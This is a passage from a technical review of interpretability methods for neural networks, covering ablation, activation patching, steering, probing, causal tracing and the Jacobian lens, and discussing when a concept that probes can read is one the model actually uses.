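4. *Cross-prompt transfer.* Copy the head's output from a prompt that asks for one operation into a similar prompt that asks for another, and check whether the model switches operation.

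Quirke tested 18 combinations of model and question type, including factual questions as a comparison. In 13 of them, Quirke found a group of five heads whose removal damaged mainly the intended type of question. A probe could tell the type of question from such groups with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93, but random heads from the same layers separated the question types at least as well. Readability alone would therefore not have identified the heads that mattered in these models.

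In Qwen, removing the five selected heads lowered log-probability by 1.875 on clock-time questions, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. For the top-ranked head, restoring its original output over the prompt repaired 0.82 of the damage, while restoring it over the answer repaired only 0.06. These results appeared to be strong evidence that the head's output causes the model to add or subtract hours.

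Quirke then copied this head's output from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. In a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the equivalent rise was 1.338, so the first rise is not evidence that the patch transferred an operation. The patch also raised other candidate answers, including impossible ones. It had carried over the general context of the source prompt, and there was no sign of a separate instruction to add.

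Other heads that passed the repair test had almost no effect when moved:

| Model and question type | Layer and head | Share of damage repaired over the prompt | Change in the source answer's log-probability after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | 0, 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8, 11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | 6, 4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25, 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

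None of the heads or groups of heads that Quirke reports testing for transfer carried an operation cleanly into another prompt.

A negative result like this is informative only if the test could have found a portable operation. Quirke ran two positive controls. In the first, Qwen received a prompt that did not specify the task, along with a direction that earlier research had shown can convey one. Qwen's success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, as the prompts in the head experiments did. In the second, Quirke trained three copies of a tiny transformer to add and subtract. One formed a compact internal signal for the operation, and changing that signal switched the operation in 94 per cent of cases, up from 4 per cent. The strongest random control reached 33 per cent. But this signal was in the residual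 stream, not in a single head's output.

So the method can work, but neither control shows that it would detect an operation carried by a head in a full-sized model. Quirke therefore does not rule out such heads. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, with 25 questions of each type. It also left out feed-forward blocks, and the operation could be spread over many heads.

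Transfer is also a stricter requirement than use, because the model could use a head that contributes to time addition only in combination with other signals in the same prompt. The failed transfers are evidence against the claim that the head carries the operation, but they don't weaken the evidence that the head is necessary.

### Editing a single direction

A head's output usually carries information about many things. To test one of them, researchers can remove a single direction d, of length 1:

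o′ = o − (o · d) d

For the toy head that writes (3, 1), removing the "idiot" direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 1). If the model then produces fewer insults, something the head wrote along that direction contributed to them. The effect could come from any property that shares the direction, such as emphasis or informality, so researchers should also remove other directions and test other behaviours.

Researchers can patch one direction as well. If a_A and a_B are a component's activity on two prompts, patching from A into B along a direction v gives

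a_B + (v · a_A − v · a_B) v

Researchers may not know which direction to patch. A popular method, distributed alignment search, learns a direction that makes the patched model give the answer that belongs to the other prompt. But training can find a direction that changes the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use.

#### The dormant-pathway illusion

Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with a very small network. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes

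output = 0 × (first) + 2 × (second) + 1 × (third) = x

The first number varies with the input but cannot affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries information from the input to the output.

Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in the hidden activity for an input of 5, along a direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The first number differs by 4 between the inputs, and the patch spreads this difference over both numbers. The hidden activity becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what an input of 5 would give. Yet neither of the first two numbers normally affects the output, and patching either one alone would have no effect.

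Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. When the model completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", earlier heads signal the position of the name to avoid. The researchers looked for this signal in the feed-forward block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream after that layer.

| Patched activity | Reduction in Mary's lead | Answers that switched to John |
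|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot leave the block | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing one direction in the block removed nearly half of Mary's lead, even though replacing everything in the block slightly strengthened the right answer. As in the toy network, most of the effect of replacing that direction depended on a part of it that the block's output matrix maps to zero.

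#### The reply, and what followed

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". They applied the same test to the toy network's third number, which everyone agrees the network uses to produce its output. After they removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output, only 20 per cent of the patch's effect remained, so the test would reject the correct answer too.

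Their calculation uses the remaining part at its reduced length. Scaling it back to length 1, as the formula for patching a direction requires, restores the full effect. But the same is true of the illusory direction, because the toy network's output depends on only one combination of the hidden numbers. With or without the rescaling, the test cannot tell the two directions apart in this network. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledged that the distinction is artificial there, since a change of coordinates makes the directions swap roles. Their argument relies more on real models, where that change would have to mix separate components.

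Wu and colleagues also argued that finding a direction that switches only 4.2 per cent of answers counts as finding nothing. A fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50 per cent in the lead, although the model would behave the same way. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure on the grounds that several components often share a task, so one that consistently removes half of the lead is important even if it can't change the answer by itself. Both points are reasonable, and a study can easily report both measures. The two groups agree that the residual stream after layer 8 carries the position signal.

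Later work has made the dispute easier to settle. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that if researchers split a component's activity into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. By that rule, the rest of GPT-2's feed-forward block would have had an effect of about −55 per cent.

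Tanyel and Ayvaz also found why patching a learned direction so often has a larger effect than patching the whole component. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so it selects directions whose effects the rest of the activity normally offsets. When they changed only the objective, to target the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. Their check is to patch the whole component and report its effect next to that of the learned direction, which takes little compute because patching the whole component involves no training.

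### Why steering can work at an unused head

Steering adds a direction to the model's activity:

x′ = x + α d

where α sets the strength. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a common choice of d, the average activity on texts with some property minus the average on texts without it.

Removing a direction has an effect only if the component was writing something along it, whereas steering adds the same term α d whatever the component writes. If a head in the toy model always writes (0, 0), removing a direction from its output changes nothing. But adding (3, 0) to its output raises the score of "idiot" by 3, because later parts of the model receive only the sum, which is the same as if the head had written (3, 0) itself. Adding the vector to the output of any other head in the layer would have the same effect. Successful steering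 therefore shows that later layers respond to a direction, but gives very little evidence about whether the steered component normally supplies it.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this on Alpaca 7B. Earlier researchers had trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads to distinguish true answers from false ones, then made the model more truthful by steering the 16 heads with the best probes. Wang and Veitch first confirmed that steering these heads worked much better than steering random ones. But each head's steering direction came from the same activity as its probe, so heads with poor probes may also have had poor steering directions.

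Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the probe-selected set, and about as well as training the output matrices throughout the model. Five of the 24 single heads they sampled at random were equally effective, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

A trained edit is more powerful than ordinary steering because its strength varies with the head's activity. The experiment therefore shows how much researchers can influence a model through almost any head, not that all heads are alike. The probe-selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. But the original comparison with random heads, which had looked convincing, mostly reflected the quality of the directions. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that random directions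 rarely steered a model at a fixed strength, but could do so once training set the strength separately for each context.

A random direction of the same size is still a useful control for ordinary steering, and a better one than no steering. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction reduced the share of social events in a model's stories by 6.6 percentage points. The chosen direction, at the same strength, raised it by 23.7 points relative to the random one. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also used random directions that disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the chosen directions did, which is a stricter control. These random directions had almost no effect on the target behaviour, while the chosen directions had a clear effect. According to the paper, this shows that the effect is specific to the direction, but not that the model represents the behaviour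 only in that direction.

### Finding a mechanism and editing it

If a component stores a fact or produces a behaviour, one would expect it to be the best place to make a change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer knows the answer. It then restores the original activity at one place and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns:

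tracing effect = p(answer | noise, activity restored) − p(answer | noise)

The researchers also edited the weights of feed-forward blocks to make the model give a false answer. If causal tracing identified the right place to edit, edits should have worked better where the tracing effect was larger. In layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

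One reason may be that the edits nearly always worked. Average success was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They found a clearer relationship when the edit closely resembled the tracing procedure, by making the model give the *correct* answer despite the noise. Even then, tracing was a much worse guide than choosing an early-to-middle layer.

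Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation by showing that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to the kind of weight edit used in these experiments. An edit can therefore also work through a dormant pathway, in a layer that never stored the fact.

Later results are more mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that don't generate text strictly from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, because edits in Dream also worked well in layers where tracing effects were small. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tried to predict when editing at a located site would succeed. Its two rules, one of which used the depth at which causal effects peaked, both failed on new families of models.

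Sometimes an error can be read at a layer, but changing that layer doesn't correct it. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied maths solutions in which a model's only error is writing a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse. They applied the logit lens to five models and found that the wrong sign usually emerged in the last quarter of the layers. Subtracting a "sign direction" there corrected 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in one test of Llama 3.3 70B, while random directions and other layers had no such effect. In Phi-4, the sign emerged just as late, but the same intervention corrected almost nothing. About 15 of Phi-4's layers contributed to the sign, and the wrong sign typically led the correct one by 17.8 logits.

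Phi-4's layers do seem to write the sign, so the failure to steer them is no evidence that the model doesn't use them. Hase and colleagues' results imply that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer stored the information, either. Someone who mainly wants to control a model can often test a weak version of the intervention without settling whether the component uses the concept. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that a model's response to a weak intervention predicted the results of stronger ones much better than measurements of where the information was did.

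### Minimum controls for testing a head

Anyone who claims that a model uses a certain head for a behaviour, such as writing insults, should have at least five things in place:

1. **A correct hook.** The code must change the head's numbers before the output matrix mixes them with those of other heads. Huang's code checks that the other heads' numbers stay the same and that the original output returns exactly once the hook is gone.
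2. **A graded metric.** Log-probabilities or logit differences can reveal effects that a count of insults would miss. Researchers should report the count too, because a score can move without any change in what the model writes.
3. **Held-out data.** Researchers who pick the heads with the largest effects will partly be picking lucky ones, so they need to measure the effects again on prompts that played no part in the choice.
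4. **Matched heads.** The comparison should use many random sets with the same number of heads from the same layers. Each set should receive the same intervention at the same strength.
5. **An off-target task.** This should be something the model does well, such as continuing polite conversations. The chosen heads should affect insults more than they affect this task, and the gap should be larger than it is for the matched heads.

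## Experiments that measured readability and use together

A study has to measure readability and use in the same network to find out how often networks use the concepts that researchers can read from them. Such studies have found concepts that are readable and used, readable but apparently unused, used but hardly readable, and readable before anything uses them. A mismatch can also come from the experiment if the intervention is too weak, the probe is poor, or the researchers intervened in the wrong place.

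### Early tests

A probe can be accurate because it has memorised the labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. These random labels have no grammatical basis, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

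On ELMo, an early language model, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on real parts of speech and 92.8 per cent on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent, a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the linear probe's score was much better evidence about ELMo.

Researchers can design a control to test for other information a probe might be detecting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with earlier states, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of their main probes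 did better on the real labels.

Control tasks make a claim of decodability more secure, but they don't test use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing properties from the language model BERT:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final vectors.
2. Delete the directions the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
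4. Let BERT predict words from the edited vectors, and compare the result with deleting the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
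| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Deleting part-of-speech information from BERT did far more damage than random deletions of the same size, so BERT clearly depended on it. The result for grammatical relations is less informative, because the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 directions in each vector, and deleting as many random directions was almost as harmful. Phrase boundaries were easy to read, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without them. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much BERT depended on the property, although six is a very small sample.

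In these tests BERT could see the word it was predicting, which is why it scored 94 per cent. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3 per cent. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when the word is hidden. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may already have processed these boundaries.

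Other researchers removed units that respond strongly to one category. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes conflicting results. Removing highly selective units one at a time did no more harm than removing other units, but removing many units together suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial. The paper attributes the conflict to redundancy. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) removed groups of units from four image-recognition networks and found only a weak relationship between the units that probes identified and the units whose removal did damage. Selectivity and average activity together predicted the damage better than selectivity alone. This may be because some informative units are barely active, so removing them changes little.

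### Readable and used

Decoding and intervention results agree closely in a transformer trained to solve Sudoku puzzles. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) studied an eight-layer model that solves 97.5 per cent of new puzzles. Linear probes on the middle layers decoded without error whether a given digit was already in a given row, column or box.

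To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers took a board on which the model was about to place a digit in a cell, and patched in three directions from the next step to make the digit appear to be already in that cell's row, column and box. At layer 4, the patch lowered the move's logit by about 25 on average and changed the model's preferred move in 99 per cent of cases. At layers 3 and 4, the new move was legal on the original board about three-quarters of the time, so the patch had not simply disrupted the model.

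In the same study, probes trained to identify the digit in each cell never exceeded 80 per cent accuracy. The model organises the board by Sudoku's constraints, so a researcher who had tried only these more obvious cell-by-cell probes would have underestimated what it represents.

Removing only part of the information about a concept can hide a network's dependence on it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a network stores a value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*). If later layers read the second copy, the network performs as well as before, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it doesn't use *y*.

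Jiang found this problem in small networks, some trained to track whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones and others to combine permutations. Deleting the probe's direction lowered their performance by at most 4.9 per cent. But a new probe trained after the deletion was as accurate as the original, so the information was still there. Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, up to 100 of the 128. In nine of ten combinations of task and network, this removed 78 to 98 per cent of the performance above chance. Deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 4 per cent.

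*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that removing a single readable unit barely changed predictions, because training had spread each feature over many units.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* is harder to classify. The researchers asked four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters to write 2,000 stories, and labelled each event by whether it changed a character's mental state, a relationship between characters or the outside world. Probes then predicted the types of upcoming events from the model's activity at the end of the current one. For the next event, the probes' average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.70 in OLMo and 0.75 in Gemma. A baseline that always made the same prediction scored about 0.47 for both models.

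The probes beat this baseline for at least four events ahead. They also beat both of the main text-only predictors for the next event, but did not beat both for later events. Their forecasts of later events may therefore reflect what the story so far makes likely.

The researchers steered the models along the probe's direction for social events, which are changes in relationships. In OLMo, adding the direction raised the share of social events, as the earlier comparison with a random direction showed. Subtracting it at the same strength lowered the share by 24 percentage points compared with no steering. In a smaller test of Gemma, adding and subtracting the direction both reduced social events at high strengths, and much of the writing broke down, even though Gemma's probes were more accurate overall. As with other steering experiments, the OLMo result shows that later layers respond to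 the direction, but not that OLMo normally uses it to plan a story. Because so much of Gemma's writing broke down, the test doesn't show whether Gemma uses the information.

### Readable but apparently unused

The clearest example of an unused concept comes from arithmetic. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three ten-layer transformers to find a digit of a number N written in base B. If D is the digit's position, counting from zero on the right, the answer is

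⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For example, 255 in base 16 has the digits 15 and 15. The formula suggests that a model might first calculate B^D, then N / B^D, and so on. The models answered 99.8 per cent of new questions correctly, and linear probes found these intermediate values in the residual stream at the position of D. The probes explained all of the variation in B^D and 96 per cent of the variation in N / B^D. Linear predictions from N, B and D themselves explained only 25 and 50 per cent.

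Darade and Thorat then replaced everything the output positions read from D's position with what they would have read in another question. Changing N or B in the other question never changed the answer, as it should have if the outputs were reading N / B^D there. When the other question differed only in D, the model switched to that question's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. The outputs therefore used only D from this position, although a probe could read much more there.

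The patch replaced the whole contribution at every layer and worked as expected for D, so a weak intervention can't explain this result. A search for the essential attention routes found mostly separate paths for N, B and D that came together only at the output, which is evidence against the intermediate values having reached the output from another position. Probes also read many of these values from untrained networks of the same design, so part of the probes' success did not depend on what the models had learned.

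#### A gap with several explanations

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) reports a similar gap in eight language models, but the reason for it is less clear. The models read text descriptions of engineering sketches and chose one of eight labels, such as "parallel" or "tangent", for the relation between two shapes. Answers were scored by macro-F1, which weights all eight labels equally. Linear probes scored 0.68 to 0.73, where chance is about 0.13, but the models' own answers scored 0.03 to 0.34. Mistral 7B answered "coincident" 99.8 per cent of the time.

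Much of the information the probes found was available without training the models. Probes on randomly initialised versions of the models scored 0.48 to 0.55. Given only the sketch's raw numbers, a non-linear classifier scored 0.70 and a linear one scored 0.37. Training therefore made the relations easier for a linear probe to read, but a probe could score highly without the model having learned geometry.

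The researchers tried to steer three of the models from "no constraint" to "parallel" by adding the average difference in activity between the two classes. At the highest strength, this produced the intended answer in 0 to 7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 to 8.2 per cent for random directions. They also used activation patching. After they corrupted the description of one shape, restoring its original activity at layer 4 recovered 75 to 84 per cent of the probe's predictions. They did not measure the effect on the models' answers, so this result is not evidence of use.

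Liang and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on several features that depend on context, in which case intervening on one direction shared by all sketches would be too crude. The models may also have misunderstood the required format. Fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs raised the scores of three models from at most 0.14 to between 0.64 and 0.70, but the training could have taught them either to express what they already represented or to represent something new. The experiment shows that the original models did not answer as well as a probe could, but not whether they use the relations for anything else.

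A negative result can depend heavily on the intervention. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, steering along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength, but replacing a whole hidden state at certain layers with one from another example changed the model's behaviour. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a network that repeatedly updates its internal states. Removing the directions that encoded task variables had about as much effect as removing random ones, whereas replacing one entire state destroyed 43 to 56 per cent of the valid paths through a maze. In both studies the network depended on the state, but the researchers had not isolated what in the state it used. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a comparable gap for a truth probe, and Quirke found one in attention heads.

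### Used but hardly readable

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the opposite mismatch in a vision transformer that counts objects. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and gives each patch a token. It also has a summary token, which the final classifier uses to produce the answer. The 12-layer model they studied counted between one and ten black shapes with 100 per cent accuracy.

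The researchers trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens. They also patched tokens in both directions between images with different counts.

| Token | Layers | Could a probe read the count? | Did patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Yes, over 90% | No |
| Summary | Middle | Yes, over 90% | No |
| Summary | Final | Yes | Yes |

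The middle-layer result is surprising because the object in the patched token appeared in both images. When one image contained objects A and B and the other only A, moving A's middle-layer token from the first image to the second made the model count two objects instead of one. The token must therefore have carried some information about the rest of the first image. Huang and Chang repeated the tests on 20 pairs of images and found the same pattern.

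Attention appears to copy the count from the object tokens to the summary token in the middle layers. This transfer is over by the final layers, so the object tokens still contain an accurate count, but it no longer affects the answer. This is partly because the model's design allows only attention to move information out of an object token. Patching that token after the last attention step therefore cannot change the answer, whatever the token contains.

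*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) reported the same problem in a two-layer language model. Patching after the first layer redirected the answer in 73 to 89 per cent of cases for the models trained to give consistent explanations, but patching after the last layer never redirected it.

The choice of probe may partly explain the weak readability in the middle layers. The probe had to predict the exact total from one token, while a patch can change the answer by carrying much vaguer information. In an image reduced from three objects to one, patching the remaining object's token raised the count to two but never to three. This suggests that the tokens carried something like "there are other objects here". A probe for that simpler property, or a non-linear probe, might have done much better.

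### Readable before it is used

The count was readable from the summary token by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang attribute this to attention, which was still writing information from the object tokens into the summary token and so overrode the earlier patches. If so, the early count might still contribute to the answer in an unpatched run, where it agrees with the information that arrives later. Researchers could test this by patching the summary token while also blocking further input from the object tokens.

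*Stories in Space* (2026) found a comparable effect in a language model. Steering at a single layer faded within a few layers and did not change the model's behaviour, while steering over a range of layers persisted to the output.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) looked for a delay during training between when probes can read the answers and when the models give them. Xun tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training and on four kinds of question. After only 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, probes separated the answers almost perfectly in every model, scoring at least 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own answers improved much more slowly, with the largest model's score rising from 0.52 to 0.91 over all of training.

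Xun then steered along each probe's direction and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same size. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random average. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering made the correct answer less likely. Steering made it more likely only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect had disappeared by step 16,000.

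Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. The experiment shows that they become readable early, but it doesn't show them becoming causal, because steering still had no detectable effect at the end of training. With 48 comparisons, one would expect about two to cross the threshold by chance.

Xun's explanation is that the models encode the information increasingly strongly along the probe's direction, while later layers use it less and less. In the largest model, activity along this direction grew 57-fold during training. Xun also argues that the steering was not too weak, because its effect stayed flat at every strength tested. In the largest model, the standard push was about half the typical size of activity along the direction, so it was not negligible.

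Jiang's example of the two copies suggests another explanation, that the probe may have found one copy of the information while later layers used another. The largest model usually favoured the right answer by the end of training, so something inside it must have carried the relevant information to the output. Xun's measurements also couldn't detect small effects in the two largest models, where the noise levels were 0.029 and 0.033 logits. The largest effect in any model was 0.016 logits. Since Liang and colleagues could read relations from untrained networks, a probe that succeeds after 1,000 steps may mostly be detecting differences in the wording of the questions.

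### Using a probe to choose where to intervene

Probing every layer takes much less compute than intervening at every layer, so researchers would like to use probes to choose where to intervene. This sometimes works. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) probed two models trained on images and text for spatial information. In Chameleon 7B, a probe restricted to a single direction was perfectly accurate at a key layer, and intervening along one direction there worked. In BAGEL, the restricted probe scored 0.73, and neither a single direction nor a set of 16 gave a selective effect. Probes that could use every direction scored at least 0.999 at every layer of both models, so they could not have shown this difference.

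If a probe does equally well at every layer, its scores don't help in choosing which layer to steer. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), probes detected errors about equally well from layer 16 to layer 22 of a Qwen model, scoring about 0.96, but the net gain from steering rose from 13 at layer 16 to 46 at layer 20.

A probe can be most accurate at one layer while intervening has the largest effect at another. Jiang fine-tuned a 12-layer Pythia model to track how deeply brackets are nested. The probe was most accurate at the last layer, but deleting its direction did the most damage four layers earlier, where it lowered the model's accuracy by 30 percentage points. Deleting random directions at that earlier layer lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

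Scores for different concepts are also hard to compare. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) identified speakers from a speech model's activity with 94.5 per cent accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3 per cent. They point out that we can't tell from these scores which property shapes the activity more.

#### Checking the intervention

Before interpreting a null result, researchers need evidence that the intervention did what they intended. Jiang recommends training a fresh probe on the edited activity, which takes little effort. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, score interventions on *completeness*, whether the target property changed as intended, and *selectivity*, which here means whether unrelated properties stayed the same. They combine the two as

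reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 therefore has a reliability of only 0.45.

Khorasani and colleagues also avoid the risk that a probe's direction differs from the one the model uses. They calculate the edit from the model's output by finding the change that most increases one word's logit relative to another's. At the last layer, this direction depends only on the two words' unembedding vectors. Like other steering, the edit is therefore more useful for controlling a model than for showing what the model normally uses.

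In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers could decode a model's final answer while it was still reasoning. They planned to steer the model's activity to see whether the answer changed, but their steering procedure failed a test they had set in advance, so they declared the result uninterpretable. In a later exploratory experiment, they swapped part of the activity, which often changed the next answer the model mentioned. The final answer changed in 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent without the swap. The researchers did not conclude that the model ignores the information, because they had not decided beforehand how small an effect would count as no effect.

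## A vocabulary readout built from effects: the Jacobian lens

The logit lens reads an internal vector as if no later layer would respond to it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describe the Jacobian lens, which includes those responses. It scores each word by how much a small change in the model's activity tends to raise or lower that word's logit. To test whether Claude uses the concepts the lens found, they also intervened on them.

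### How the lens works

Suppose a researcher changes one number in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at *t* and at later positions. If the change is small enough, its effects are proportional to its size. The Jacobian is the matrix of these proportions, and each entry is the change in one number of the final stream per unit of change in one number at layer ℓ.

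The lens takes three steps:

1. Calculate Jacobians for about 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, covering the effect of each position on itself and on later positions.
2. Average them to get one matrix per layer:

   J_ℓ = average of ( ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ) over prompts and over positions with t′ ≥ t

3. Multiply the activity *h* at that layer by the matrix, then apply the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

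   JacobianLens(h) = LogitLens(J_ℓ h)

If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens would be the ordinary logit lens. The difference matters when layers use different coordinates. In the toy model where a later layer swaps the numbers for politeness and hostility, the logit lens misread the mainly polite vector (3, 1) as "idiot". The Jacobian of that layer makes the same swap, so the Jacobian lens converts (3, 1) to (1, 3) before scoring the words. The scores are then 3 for "please", 2 for "table" and 1 for "idiot".

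The logit lens estimates a direct effect, while the Jacobian lens estimates the total effect of a small change. If a later head usually erases most of what an earlier one writes, the Jacobian lens's average matrix reflects that. The matrix also includes effects on words the model writes several positions later.

The tuned lens also uses a matrix for each layer, but it can show the model's eventual output instead of an intermediate step. On one question with the answer "red", Claude first had to work out that the question was about Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens recovered the most steps in every set, although its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. It was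 the worst of the three at the separate task of predicting the next word.

### What the average leaves out

The matrix for a layer is the same on every prompt. Suppose some activity raises the logit of "idiot" by 3 on nine prompts out of ten, but lowers it by 2 on the tenth, where the model is about to apologise. The average effect is +2.5, so the lens will favour "idiot" on all ten. The readout therefore describes what the activity tends to make the model say, and may be wrong about a particular prompt. If the effect were +3 on half of the prompts and −3 on the other half, the average would be zero and the lens would show no effect.

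Gurnee and colleagues average across contexts to separate the model's general tendency to produce a word from its use of a concept in one context. But the matrix describes the effects of small changes, and researchers multiply it by the whole activation. Because later layers are non-linear, removing the whole activation could have a quite different effect from the one the matrix predicts.

The lens also can't name a concept that takes more than one token. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. The readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. The researchers don't know whether the lens fails to read those layers or whether the layers contain nothing that Claude could put into words.

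### Swapping one concept for another

The lens may show "soccer" just before Claude names soccer as the sport it has chosen. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, calls this "just a correlation", because the activity might only reflect a decision made elsewhere. The researchers therefore swapped concepts inside the model.

Each word has a lens vector, the direction that raises its lens score fastest. To replace a source word *s* with a target word *t*, the researchers find the amounts c_s and c_t of the two lens vectors that best fit the current activity, and exchange these amounts. This is the same as

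h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

where v_s and v_t are the lens vectors. If the activity contains neither concept, the swap does nothing. A successful swap is therefore better evidence of use than successful steering. It shows that later layers respond to the concept at about the strength it already had. It doesn't exclude other routes to the original answer.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". The lens shows "spider", although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude answered "6". On 50 questions with an unspoken step, similar swaps made the matching new answer Claude's first choice in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

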